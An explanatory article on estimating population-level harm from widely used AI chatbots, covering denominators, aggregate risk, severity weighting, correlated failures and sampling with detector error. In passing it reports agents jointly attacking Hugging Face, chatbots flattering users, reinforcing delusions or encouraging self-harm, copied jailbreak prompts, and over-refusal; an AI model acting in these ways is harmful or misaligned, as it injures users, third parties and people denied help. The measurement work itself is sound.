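# Measuring harm from AI systems used by millions: population rates, tail risk and sampling

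## What is being counted: responses, conversations, users and harms

Measuring population-level harm from AI means estimating how much damage a system does across everyone who uses it in a given period. Most of the work concerns chatbots built on language models. Developers usually test these systems on a fixed set of prompts and report a per-conversation error rate, which is the share of test conversations in which the system does something wrong or harmful. A population-level metric instead measures harm across all users and uses, for instance as the number of people affected per week or as total severity. The two measures can differ greatly, because a system that rarely errs in a single conversation may still err thousands of times a day if enough people use it.

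ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Three years earlier it had 100 million, according to the OpenAI figures listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). With twelve times as many users, the share who meet a failure in a week would have to fall to a twelfth of what it was to keep the number of people affected the same. In July 2025, when ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users, it received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to hirado.hu's *Rekordokat dönt a ChatGPT használata* (2025), and the volume today is presumably higher. Test sets are far smaller, typically holding hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

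### Expected count and the chance of at least one

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in a footnote. If a model answers a million queries a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. This is an average over many days, and any single day may have none or several.

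If outcomes are independent, the probability that all million queries in a day produce harmless outputs is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is about 1/e, or 37%. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore about 63%. About 37% of days have exactly one and 26% have two or more, which keeps the average at one per day. Angell and colleagues give both the average and the chance of at least one as 1. They approximate that chance as the number of queries times the risk per query, which works well only when the product is far below 1.

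The gap between the two numbers depends on volume. At the same one-in-a-million risk per query:

| Queries a day | Expected harmful outputs a day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 2.5 billion | 2,500 | practically 100% |

In the last row, the chance of at least one harmful output is uninformative, because a developer could halve the risk per query and prevent 1,250 harmful outputs a day without changing the figure in the right-hand column. In the first row, the two columns agree, so either measure can be used.

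Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance of at least one harmful response the aggregate risk, and they don't assume that all queries are equally dangerous. Each query i has its own elicitation probability p_i, the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. The chance that no query produces the behaviour is the product of the (1 − p_i), and aggregate risk is 1 minus that product. The expected count of harmful responses is the sum of the p_i. They focus on behaviours such as giving out usable instructions for a chemical weapon, where one success may be a catastrophe and a second matters much less. For bad medical advice or flattery of a foolish plan, where each case does limited damage to one person, the expected count is more useful. It also keeps falling as the system improves, even while aggregate risk stays near 100%.

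### The denominator

A rate is the number of cases divided by the number of units in which a case could have occurred. Counting cases requires a rule for what qualifies as one. For a chatbot, the unit may be a response, a conversation, a user, or a user active in a given week (a user-week). The choice of unit also affects statistics that don't measure harm. When OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, the journalist Kantrowitz asked the company's consumer product lead, in an interview titled *OpenAI*, whether 20 prompts in one conversation count as one search or many. Each question that triggers a web search counts separately, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Counting by conversation would have given a smaller number for the same activity.

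The effect is much larger for harm. Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in a thousand, each conversation has ten responses, and a failed conversation contains one bad response. Then 0.1% of conversations fail, and 0.01% of responses are bad. A person who has 500 conversations a year has nearly ten a week, so about 1% of such users encounter a failure in any given week. Over the whole year, the chance of avoiding every failure is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so about 39% of these users encounter at least one. A developer could correctly report the 0.01% figure and a critic the 39% figure for the same system.

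The yearly figure rests on an assumption that the response and conversation figures do not need, namely that failures fall independently and that every user runs the same risk. Suppose instead that all the failures fall on a tenth of the users, whose conversations go wrong 1% of the time, and that the other nine tenths never see one:

| Unit of counting | Share with a failure, same risk for all users | Share with a failure, all failures among a tenth of users |
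|---|---|---|
| Response | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Conversation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| User active in a given week | 0.96% | 0.92% |
| User over a year | 39% | 9.9% |

Both columns have the same number of failures. People who encounter any failure encounter an average of 1.3 a year in the left column and five in the right. A per-conversation error rate, however precise, cannot distinguish these two cases, yet the right-hand case may well be worse for a harm that builds with repetition.

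There is some evidence that failures cluster. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched chatbot responses for eight kinds of worrying behaviour, including claims to have emotions and promises to agree with the user whatever happens. In DelusionEval, a collection of multi-turn conversations, these behaviours occurred together in one response, and continued from one turn to the next, far more often than they would if they were independent. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a tool that flags risks to people while they use a chatbot, also found that risk was "heavily concentrated in a small slice of conversations". These findings of clustering within and between conversations suggest reading 39% as a ceiling for such a chatbot. Neither study reports how failures were spread over users in a year, so the results don't show how far below 39% the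 true figure would lie.

Users also differ in how much they use the system. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A rate per message therefore gives more weight to heavy users than a rate per user, which counts each person once. A rate per user also depends on who counts as a user. The same analysis treats people as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, and it excludes everyone under 18, so a harm rate with that denominator would leave out minors.

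The length of the period matters for the same reason. Google's Gemini and Meta's assistant each have at least a billion users a month, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing those numbers with ChatGPT's, which are weekly. Somebody who opens a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly count and in about a quarter of the weekly ones. Comparing two companies' harm rates requires the same period and the same unit. Within one company, the unit alone can change a figure severalfold. OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of a week's users and in 0.01% of messages.

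### The numerator: from a user in difficulty to harm

Those OpenAI percentages count people who seem unwell, not bad answers, let alone injuries. Discussions of chatbot harm often conflate a user in difficulty, a bad response, a user the response influenced, and harm done.

Rates based on different counts can differ widely. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one week, and 1,000 of them are in a mental health crisis when they write. The chatbot answers 20 of the 1,000 badly. Five of those 20 believe the answer or act on it, and one comes to harm who would otherwise have been safe. It would be correct to report that 0.1% of users were in crisis, that 2% of users in crisis got a bad answer, or that the chatbot led to harm for one user in a million. The first figure would be the same if every answer had been perfect, and the second doesn't cover the other 999,000 users. Only the third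 is a rate of harm. It is also the hardest to obtain, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot, which conversation logs don't contain.

Harm also does not always pass through every step. A person who was in no difficulty can follow a wrong dosage and fall ill. There may also be no single bad response to find. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that some risk develops through repetition, order and feedback in daily use, so a series of acceptable replies can still leave a user worse off. The paper also notes that repetition can help people learn or get useful support. If its argument is right, even a perfect count of bad responses will miss part of the harm, and the natural unit to measure is the user over time.

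Incident records can mix responses, users and harms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) starts from a question about conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many of these per calendar year does the system encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them? The question specifies the population, situation, response and period needed to define a rate, but the incidents that matched it were of different kinds. Both matches from 2024 were individual suicides. Those from 2025 were six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking, three reports of safety tests that had elicited the bad response, and three composite accounts, one of which relied on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

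Twelve matches from 2025 include people who came to harm, responses that testers provoked on purpose, and a statistic about users in distress, so adding them up gives no meaningful total. The question was about bad answers, and the individual cases are a weak sample of those because a bad answer that a user ignored would seldom become a news story. Most matches other than the composite accounts involved physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed.

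Akpinar and colleagues count the system's behaviour rather than trying to count harm from conversations, and they treat each instance as a risk factor. Psychological harm, they argue, depends on the person and may emerge over many exchanges, and a developer's records do not include the outcome. One affectionate or flattering reply may be benign, and they do not take a single flagged reply as evidence of harm. This approach is sensible because the system's behaviour is what a developer can both see and change. But their counts do not measure how often the behaviour leads to injury, which still has to be established with evidence about people.

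### Where the numbers come from

An offline evaluation tests a system on a fixed set of prompts or conversations, outside live use and often before release. Production traffic consists of the real conversations people have with a released system. Prevalence is the share of real messages, conversations or users in a period that show a given feature, such as signs of a crisis or a bad response. Measuring it requires production traffic or a fair sample of it.

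Offline evaluations tend to be hard on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company selects test cases that are likely to produce undesired responses, and that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Estimating a population rate from such a test requires at least the prevalence of similar cases. Suppose a system fails on 10% of a set of crisis conversations, and such conversations make up 0.02% of messages. The implied rate is 0.002% of all messages, or 50,000 failures a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. This estimate assumes that live cases are as difficult as the test cases. Because the test cases were chosen for difficulty, live cases are probably easier and the estimate is probably too high, by an amount that can't be determined from the test.

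To build their classifiers, Akpinar and colleagues generated prompts to elicit the eight behaviours, collected 47,062 responses, and labelled nearly every response for all eight. Of the 373,873 labels, 2.7% were positive. Each label covers one response and one behaviour, so the 2.7% is a share of these pairs rather than of responses. Because a response can show several behaviours, the share of responses with at least one could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%. Neither figure would show how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to provoke them, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

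Nobody can read billions of messages, so a count over production traffic also needs a detector, the classifier or grading model that decides whether a conversation counts as a case. The best-performing detector in the Microsoft study works in two stages. A simple statistical model screens every response and passes the likely cases to a large language model, and a response counts only if both models classify it as a case. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the screening eliminated 97.1% of the calls to the more expensive language model. Detector errors are measured by precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are cases, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags. Every published prevalence depends on the detector used, and for rare features the detector's errors can distort the figure badly.

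A company deciding whether to release or withdraw a system could therefore have four figures for the same behaviour: an error rate from an offline evaluation, an aggregate risk, a weekly prevalence among users, and a small count of documented injuries. These figures could differ by several orders of magnitude. Which of them should guide the decision, and what evidence is needed to estimate it?

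## Ways to add up harm, and why equal error rates can hide different risks

Two chatbots that each fail in one conversation in 10,000 can do very different amounts of harm, depending largely on how severe the failures are, which users they affect, and whether they happen separately or all at once. The error rate doesn't measure any of these factors. A company choosing between the two chatbots needs a way to add up the harm, and the method it picks can determine which chatbot looks safer.

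### Five measures

Suppose n conversations take place in some period, where conversation i fails with probability p_i and a failure there would do harm of severity s_i.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of cases | sum of p_i | Severity, and repeated failures for one person |
| Severity-weighted expected harm | sum of p_i × s_i | Who bears the harm, and how it varies from day to day |
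| Aggregate risk | 1 − ∏(1 − p_i) | Severity, and every case after the first |
| Distinct people affected | sum over users of [1 − ∏(1 − p_i)] | Severity, and every later case for the same person |
| Conditional value at risk | mean loss in the worst α share of outcomes | Everything outside that share |

In the formula for distinct people, the product covers one user's conversations, so the bracketed term is that user's aggregate risk. The two formulas with a product hold only if failures are independent.

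Conditional value at risk comes from finance. To estimate it for α = 5% from 1,000 days of records, an analyst would rank the days by total harm and average the worst 50. This measures the severe days that an ordinary average smooths over, but it requires a lot of data because the other 950 days only help to show where the tail begins. The choice of α is also a matter of judgement.

A severity-weighted sum is easiest to follow when severity is measured in money. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) estimate what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, might cost a medium-sized platform in a year. They multiply 3.6 million queries a year by the 1% share that try to provoke such failures, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a legal claim, and damages of $31,591 per claim. The result is about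 $14,000, which they round to $10,000.

The same inputs imply 0.43 claims a year, so about two years in three would pass without a claim, and $14,000 poorly describes any actual year. The damages figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the largest awards. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations higher at $2.9 million. If awards follow a log-normal distribution, these two figures imply an ordinary mean of about $400,000 per claim, which raises the expected yearly cost to roughly $175,000. A few very bad cases can make up most of a severity-weighted sum, and there is usually the least data about those cases.

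Jones and colleagues add two measures. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the queries, and behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose one deployment has a single query that produces a harmful answer half the time, and another has 5,000 queries that each do so once in 10,000 tries. If users send each query once, both deployments have an expected count of 0.5. Aggregate risk is 50% in the first and 39% in the second. Worst-query risk is 5,000 times higher in the first, and its one dangerous query is much easier to find and fix than the 5,000 in the second.

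### Two models, one error rate

Take two models, A and B. Each has a million users who hold one conversation a day, and each fails in one conversation in 10,000, or 100 times a day on average. Every failure of model A costs 10 units of harm, and its failures fall on users at random and independently. Model B is identical to A except for one change at a time:

- **Rare severe failures:** 999 failures in 1,000 cost 1 unit each, and the remaining one costs 5,000.
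- **Same 1,000 users:** all failures fall on the same 1,000 people, whose conversations go wrong 10% of the time.
- **Bad days:** the model fails about 90 times on most days, but each day has a 1% chance of being a bad one with about 1,095 failures.

| Measure | Model A | B, rare severe failures | B, same 1,000 users | B, bad days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
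| Chance of at least one failure a day | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| Expected harm a day | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People affected in a year | 35,800 | 35,800 | 1,000 | 35,800 |
| Mean harm on the worst 5% of days | 1,200 | 5,600 | 1,200 | 3,100 |
| Mean harm on the worst 1% of days | 1,300 | 7,500 | 1,300 | 11,000 |

B does 40% less expected harm than A, but its worst days are more than four times as bad because, once every ten days on average, it has a failure that does 5,000 units of harm. A never has one. If each of these failures did more than 9,001 units of harm, B would do more expected harm than A.

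When all of B's failures fall on the same 1,000 people, B affects a thirty-sixth as many people as A, but each of them experiences 36 or 37 failures a year, while almost everyone affected by A experiences just one. Which is worse depends on how repeated failures add to the harm. If the first failure teaches people to double-check and later ones do no damage, B does a thirty-sixth of A's harm. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, a crude model of a delusion that strengthens with each confirmation, B does 36 times as much harm as A. A severity-weighted sum with a fixed severity for each failure comes out equal for A and B, because it assumes that a person's tenth failure adds as much harm as someone else's first.

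Bad days change only the last two rows. At α = 5%, B looks worse with rare severe failures than with bad days, and at α = 1% the order reverses. One day in a hundred is bad, so the average over the worst 5% of days includes four fairly ordinary days for each bad one. An assessor who reports conditional value at risk at a single α is therefore also choosing which model looks worse.

Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios in which a US teenager discloses a suicide attempt that caused injury. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored below "good" on a counselling-quality scale in 12.5% of responses. The estimated burden, which multiplies exposure by severity and by how far responses fell short, was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had about 20 times as many of these conversations, an estimated 46,200 a month compared with 2,300, because ChatGPT reaches far more teenagers.

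Since the burden differs by less than the exposure does, GPT-5.6 Sol must have done roughly a third less harm per conversation on Yu and colleagues' scoring. The shared 12.5% hides both this difference and the opposite one in total burden. The burden figure shows where an improvement would reach the most teenagers, while a parent choosing a chatbot for one child would need the figure per conversation. Both figures are rough because they rest on an assumed number of conversations per teenager and on a grading model that exactly matched an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Yu and colleagues present them as potential exposure and make no claim about actual injuries.

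### Why failures arrive together

The bad days in the example correspond to a very weak correlation between failures. If every conversation has the same failure probability p, and ρ is the correlation between failures in any two conversations, then

variance of the daily total = n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the variance when failures are independent, and the bracket accounts for correlation between pairs of conversations. With a million conversations and p = 0.0001, independent failures give a standard deviation of 10. With ρ = 0.0001, the bracket equals 101 and the standard deviation rises to about 100. The average stays at 100 failures a day.

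A correlation of 0.0001 means that learning of one failure raises the chance of failure in another conversation that day from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The effect is too small to notice in a single pair of conversations, but it adds up across the about 500 billion pairs in a million conversations. It also changes how a developer should interpret a day with 150 failures. That count would be five standard deviations above the average if failures were independent, almost certainly indicating a fault, but it is only half a standard deviation above when ρ = 0.0001.

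When a single model serves everyone, its failures are correlated for several reasons. All users get the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), hidden instructions and updates, so an update that makes the model more flattering affects everyone at once. A prompt that defeats the safeguards works for anyone who copies it. After a drug recall, thousands of people may ask the same question on the same afternoon, so one gap in the model's knowledge can cause thousands of failures. AI agents can also influence each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, concerns an incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, so their runs were not independent.

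Research on shared systems began with simpler algorithms that screen job or loan applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They prove that this can make decisions worse overall, even without an unexpected shock and even when the algorithm is more accurate than what any one decision-maker would otherwise use. The result applies to decision-makers whose choices affect each other, such as firms competing for the same candidates. Most chatbot users do not compete in this way, so only the correlation of errors carries over to chatbots.

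To capture the perspective of the person affected, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. This is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10% of people, and their failures are independent, both should fail the same 1%. If both fail the same 5% instead, the measure is 5. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised homogenisation on three datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how the model was adapted.

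The measure applies directly when someone asks a second chatbot to check the first. If each independently fails on 1% of medical questions, both are wrong once in 10,000 questions. If both products run the same model in the same way, both could be wrong once in 100. *Monoculture* in this sense is avoidable in principle. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that many tasks have multiple equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A mix of such models would have the same error rate as any one of them but spread the errors over different people.

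Copies of one language model tend to fail together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open model bet on questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors correlated at about 0.70, compared with 0.40 for pairs of different models. For N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent forecasters is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where the denominator is the bracket from the variance formula. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies did no better.

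Preference optimisation, the stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer, was part of the cause. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. All the models were far smaller than today's leading ones. The questions also target common misconceptions, which may inflate the correlation.

The 0.70 correlation is for copies answering the *same* question. Most people in a day's traffic ask different things, so 0.70 should not be used in the formula for that traffic, but it suggests that a small ρ could easily arise. Before release, a developer does not know which questions its model will get wrong. If failures on the same question correlate at 0.70 and failures on different questions are uncorrelated, ρ reaches 0.0001 when one pair of conversations in 7,000 involves the same question. This is a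 rough calculation that applies a figure for common errors to rare ones, but it suggests that 0.0001 is a modest value for ρ.

Spreading users over several models would help if the models failed independently. Suppose ten models each handle 100,000 conversations a day, with ρ = 0.0001 within each model and no correlation between models. The average is still 100 failures a day, but the standard deviation falls from 100 to 33. But models from different companies may not be that independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the forecasts may reflect answers leaked into the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, which checks whether two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. According to Begin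 and colleagues, it found widespread correlation across more than 350 models.

These correlations depend on what counts as independence. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed results from 72 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and from 451 models on 11,994 others. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also prove that any pattern of joint failure can be expressed as independent failure given some hidden factor. For Model B, that factor is whether the day is a bad one, and its failures are correlated only for someone who doesn't know this in advance.

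This dispute matters less for measuring a day's total harm than for explaining why models agree. If 5,000 people ask a hard question on one day and the model gets it wrong, there are 5,000 failures, whether the cause is the question's difficulty or a flaw particular to that model. The cause does matter for the remedy, because a second model catches a flaw particular to the first but offers little protection on a question that is hard for every model.

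In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have overstated the dangers of shared algorithms. The most common complaint is that a shared hiring algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whichever algorithms firms use. This reply does not help a chatbot developer, because the number of people a chatbot harms isn't fixed, and giving one person bad medical advice doesn't spare anyone else.

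Two of their other points do apply here. Faults are easier to trace and correct in a single system, since outcomes depend on one algorithm. A single system can also combine many judgements. In their hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged all firms' estimates chose better candidates than firms using separate algorithms, although they doubt that such pooling is always practical. So a single widely used chatbot may have fewer failures on average than a mix of weaker ones, but many more failures on its worst days.

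### Small risks to many people

A developer has to decide whether to concentrate on a few users at high risk or on everyone. Epidemiologists have long faced the same choice. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguishes the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease, and argues that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 and over faced a risk of at least 13 per 1,000 births, but had only 13% of the cases because they had 1% of the births. Mothers under 30 had 51% of the cases at a risk of 0.7 per 1,000, because they had 78% of the births.

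Whether this holds for a given harm depends on the size of the high-risk group and how much higher its risk is. If a share h of people has r times the risk of everyone else, that group produces most of the cases only when r exceeds (1 − h)/h. The older mothers, at 1% of all mothers, would have needed more than 99 times the risk of the rest, but they had about 15 times. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that group would need more than about 1,400 times the risk of other users.

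A wrong drug dosage can harm almost anyone who asks about a drug, so a risk ratio of 1,400 is implausible there and most cases should come from ordinary users. Such a ratio is conceivable for a chatbot that reinforces delusions, because people with no tendency to psychosis may face almost no risk. In medicine, the share of cases that come from high-risk people also varies by disease. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population for 29 years and found that most future cases of dementia will come from people at normal risk. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, points out that measures aimed at a high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases arise in that group.

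The second part of Rose's argument concerns traits that vary continuously, such as blood pressure. When a whole population shifts slightly, the number of people past a dangerous level can change a lot. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and everyone moves up by a tenth of a standard deviation, a change hardly anyone would notice. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. That is a 26% increase, or about 60,000 more people in a population of ten million.

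For habits, the data on alcohol offer some support. *Public mental health from an international perspective* reports that average consumption correlates closely with the prevalence of problem drinking, and that an average only 15 ml a week lower was associated with considerably less of it. Moderate drinkers also account for most of the disease that alcohol causes, according to *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*. But heavy drinkers' consumption is included in the average, so some of the correlation is arithmetic. It does not prove that a small change among moderate drinkers causes a change among heavy ones.

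This calculation is harder to apply to beliefs than to drinking. Doctors know roughly how the risk of a stroke rises with blood pressure, but no comparable curve links a slightly stronger belief to an injury. The calculation also assumes that everyone moves in the same direction. A chatbot prone to harmful agreement would push users towards the views they already hold, so opinions could spread out while the average stayed the same. If the standard deviation grows by a tenth around an unchanged average, the share of people beyond the same upper level rises from 2.3% to 3.5%, and the share at the opposite extreme grows equally. That is twice the increase from the shift in the average, and a survey that tracked only average opinion would show no change.

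An influence is also hard to detect when everyone is equally exposed to it. Rose remarked that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparisons between patients would make lung cancer look like a genetic disease. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* reports a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths occurred among smokers. When one model serves nearly everyone, comparing harmed users with unharmed ones will mostly show who was vulnerable. To see what the model contributes, researchers need to compare its users with people who use a different model or none, or compare harm before and after an update.

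*Combating Disease Mongering* recalls Rose's own warning that when a measure is applied to everyone, each person gains little but is exposed to its side effects. In one trial he cited, a cholesterol drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though only about one in 1,000 people a year had a fatal complication. He was more confident about removing a harmful exposure than about adding a protective treatment. By analogy, it is safer for a developer to stop training its model to flatter than to add warnings to every answer, because the warnings may put some people off advice they need.

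### Severity weights and the worst cases

Choosing between a remedy for everyone and one for a few often requires comparing many small harms with a few grave ones. A severity-weighted sum does this by giving each grade of harm a weight, but critics object that the choice of weights is arbitrary. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 grade severity and only 14 of those justify their grades. Their own test of responses to teenagers uses expert judgement to assign four grades of need weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten cases in the lowest grade above zero therefore count as much as one in the highest. Another panel of experts might have chosen 50 or 500, and no experiment could show which panel was right.

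Some people reject the sum itself, so better evidence about weights would not settle everything. If a death counts as a million units and a wasted evening as ten, then 100,000 wasted evenings equal a death, and with any finite weights, some number of wasted evenings will. Someone who thinks no number of wasted evenings could justify a death will reject every version of the sum. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar argument about hiring. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people shut out of every job could reasonably reject the system that excludes them if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion. Applied to chatbots, this argument would give a person who suffers a grave harm a complaint that small benefits to millions of others do not cancel.

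A developer can address much of this by reporting each severity band separately. In the two-model example, the report would show that A has 100 moderate failures a day, while B has about 100 minor ones a day and a severe one every ten days. If one model does better in every band, readers don't need weights to rank them. If each model does better in some bands, as here, the developer can publish the weight at which the ranking flips, and readers can judge whether a severe failure is worse than 9,001 minor ones. Someone still has to decide where each band begins, and a company under pressure may be tempted to classify a borderline case just below the worst band.

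For the worst band, a developer can also set a limit that no improvement elsewhere can offset, as engineers do when they set a target probability of dangerous failure for industrial equipment. A limit of one severe failure a year would rule out B, which averages about 36 a year, whatever its expected harm. At a million conversations a day, that limit allows one severe failure in 365 million conversations. The limit has to apply to a period of time, because a limit per conversation would allow more failures as traffic grows.

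No ordinary test set can confirm a rate that low, which is one reason researchers try to forecast rare failures from the most dangerous queries in a smaller sample. Setting a limit still involves a trade-off between small and grave harms, since a limit of one severe failure a year allows one. A developer might also meet the limit by having the model refuse more questions, including some from people who needed an answer. Those refusals belong in the report too, in the band that matches their consequences.

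## Sampling conversations and correcting for detector error

Reading a random sample of conversations is the most direct way to estimate how often a chatbot fails. But the sample will usually contain no examples of a rare failure, and finding none puts a looser upper limit on the failure rate than one might expect.

Suppose reviewers read n independent conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no failures in 1,000 conversations, the upper bound is 0.3%, or 300,000 failures a day at 100 million conversations a day. To rule out more than 10,000 failures a day, they would need to read 30,000 conversations without finding one. To rule out a rate above one severe failure in 365 million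 conversations, they would need to read about 1.1 billion without finding one.

If the sample does contain a few failures, the textbook margin of error behaves badly. Three failures in 1,000 conversations give 0.3% plus or minus 0.34 percentage points, a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. For an observed rate p̂ and 95% confidence (z = 1.96), its two ends are

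[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Three failures in 1,000 give an interval from 0.10% to 0.88%, so the developer knows the rate only to within a factor of nine. Very large samples give a narrow interval. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found signs in 0.048% of them that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality, with an interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. This interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it would be just as narrow if the classifier used to detect these conversations were badly wrong.

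Both methods assume that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same person usually aren't. The earlier chatbot fails in one conversation in 10,000, always with the same 1,000 of its million users. If reviewers read one conversation from each of 10,000 users, they find no failures 37% of the time. If they read 100 conversations from each of 100 users, they find none 90% of the time, because the sample usually includes none of those 1,000 users.

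The earlier formula for forecasters with correlated errors also applies to conversations from the same user. With a correlation of about 0.1, 100 conversations from one user count as about nine independent ones. The 10,000 conversations from 100 users then count as about 920, and the upper bound from a clean sample rises from 0.03% to 0.33%. A developer can avoid the problem by taking one conversation per user, or allow for it by resampling whole users when computing the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used the second approach, resampling 82 whole papers 10,000 times because comments on the same paper tend to be alike.

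Failures also cluster by day. If failures multiply on one day in a hundred, a sample from a single week has a 93% chance of including no such day.

### Sampling more where failures are likely

Most of the labels in a simple random sample go to conversations that were never likely to fail. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups (strata) by expected risk and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose a quick classifier can pick out 5% of traffic in which 1% of conversations fail, while the rest fails 0.01% of the time. The overall rate is 0.0595%. With 10,000 human labels to spend, the two methods compare as follows:

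| | Simple random sample | Stratified sample, best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the riskier 5% of traffic | about 500 | 3,437 |
| Labels in the other 95% | about 9,500 | 6,563 |
| Failures the reviewers expect to find | 6 | 35 |
| Standard error, as a share of the true rate | 41% | 24% |

The best allocation gives each group labels in proportion to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is its share of traffic and p its failure rate. A simple random sample would need about 28,000 labels to reach the same error. Almost all of the gain comes from moving labels to the riskier group. Fixing the split at exactly 500 and 9,500 would leave the error at 41%.

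The stratified sample overrepresents failures, so its results need reweighting. Suppose reviewers find 34 failures among the 3,437 riskier conversations and one among the other 6,563. The raw failure rate is 35 in 10,000, or 0.35%. The correct estimate multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of traffic and adds the results: 5% × 0.99% + 95% × 0.015% = 0.064%. At 100 million conversations a day, each failure found in the riskier group represents about 1,450 conversations, while the one in the other group represents about 14,500, or 23% of the estimated total. If reviewers had missed that failure, or the sample had included a conversation without a failure instead, the estimated daily total would have been 49,000 instead of 64,000. The lower-risk group accounts for about two thirds of the remaining variance, which is why most of the labels still go there.

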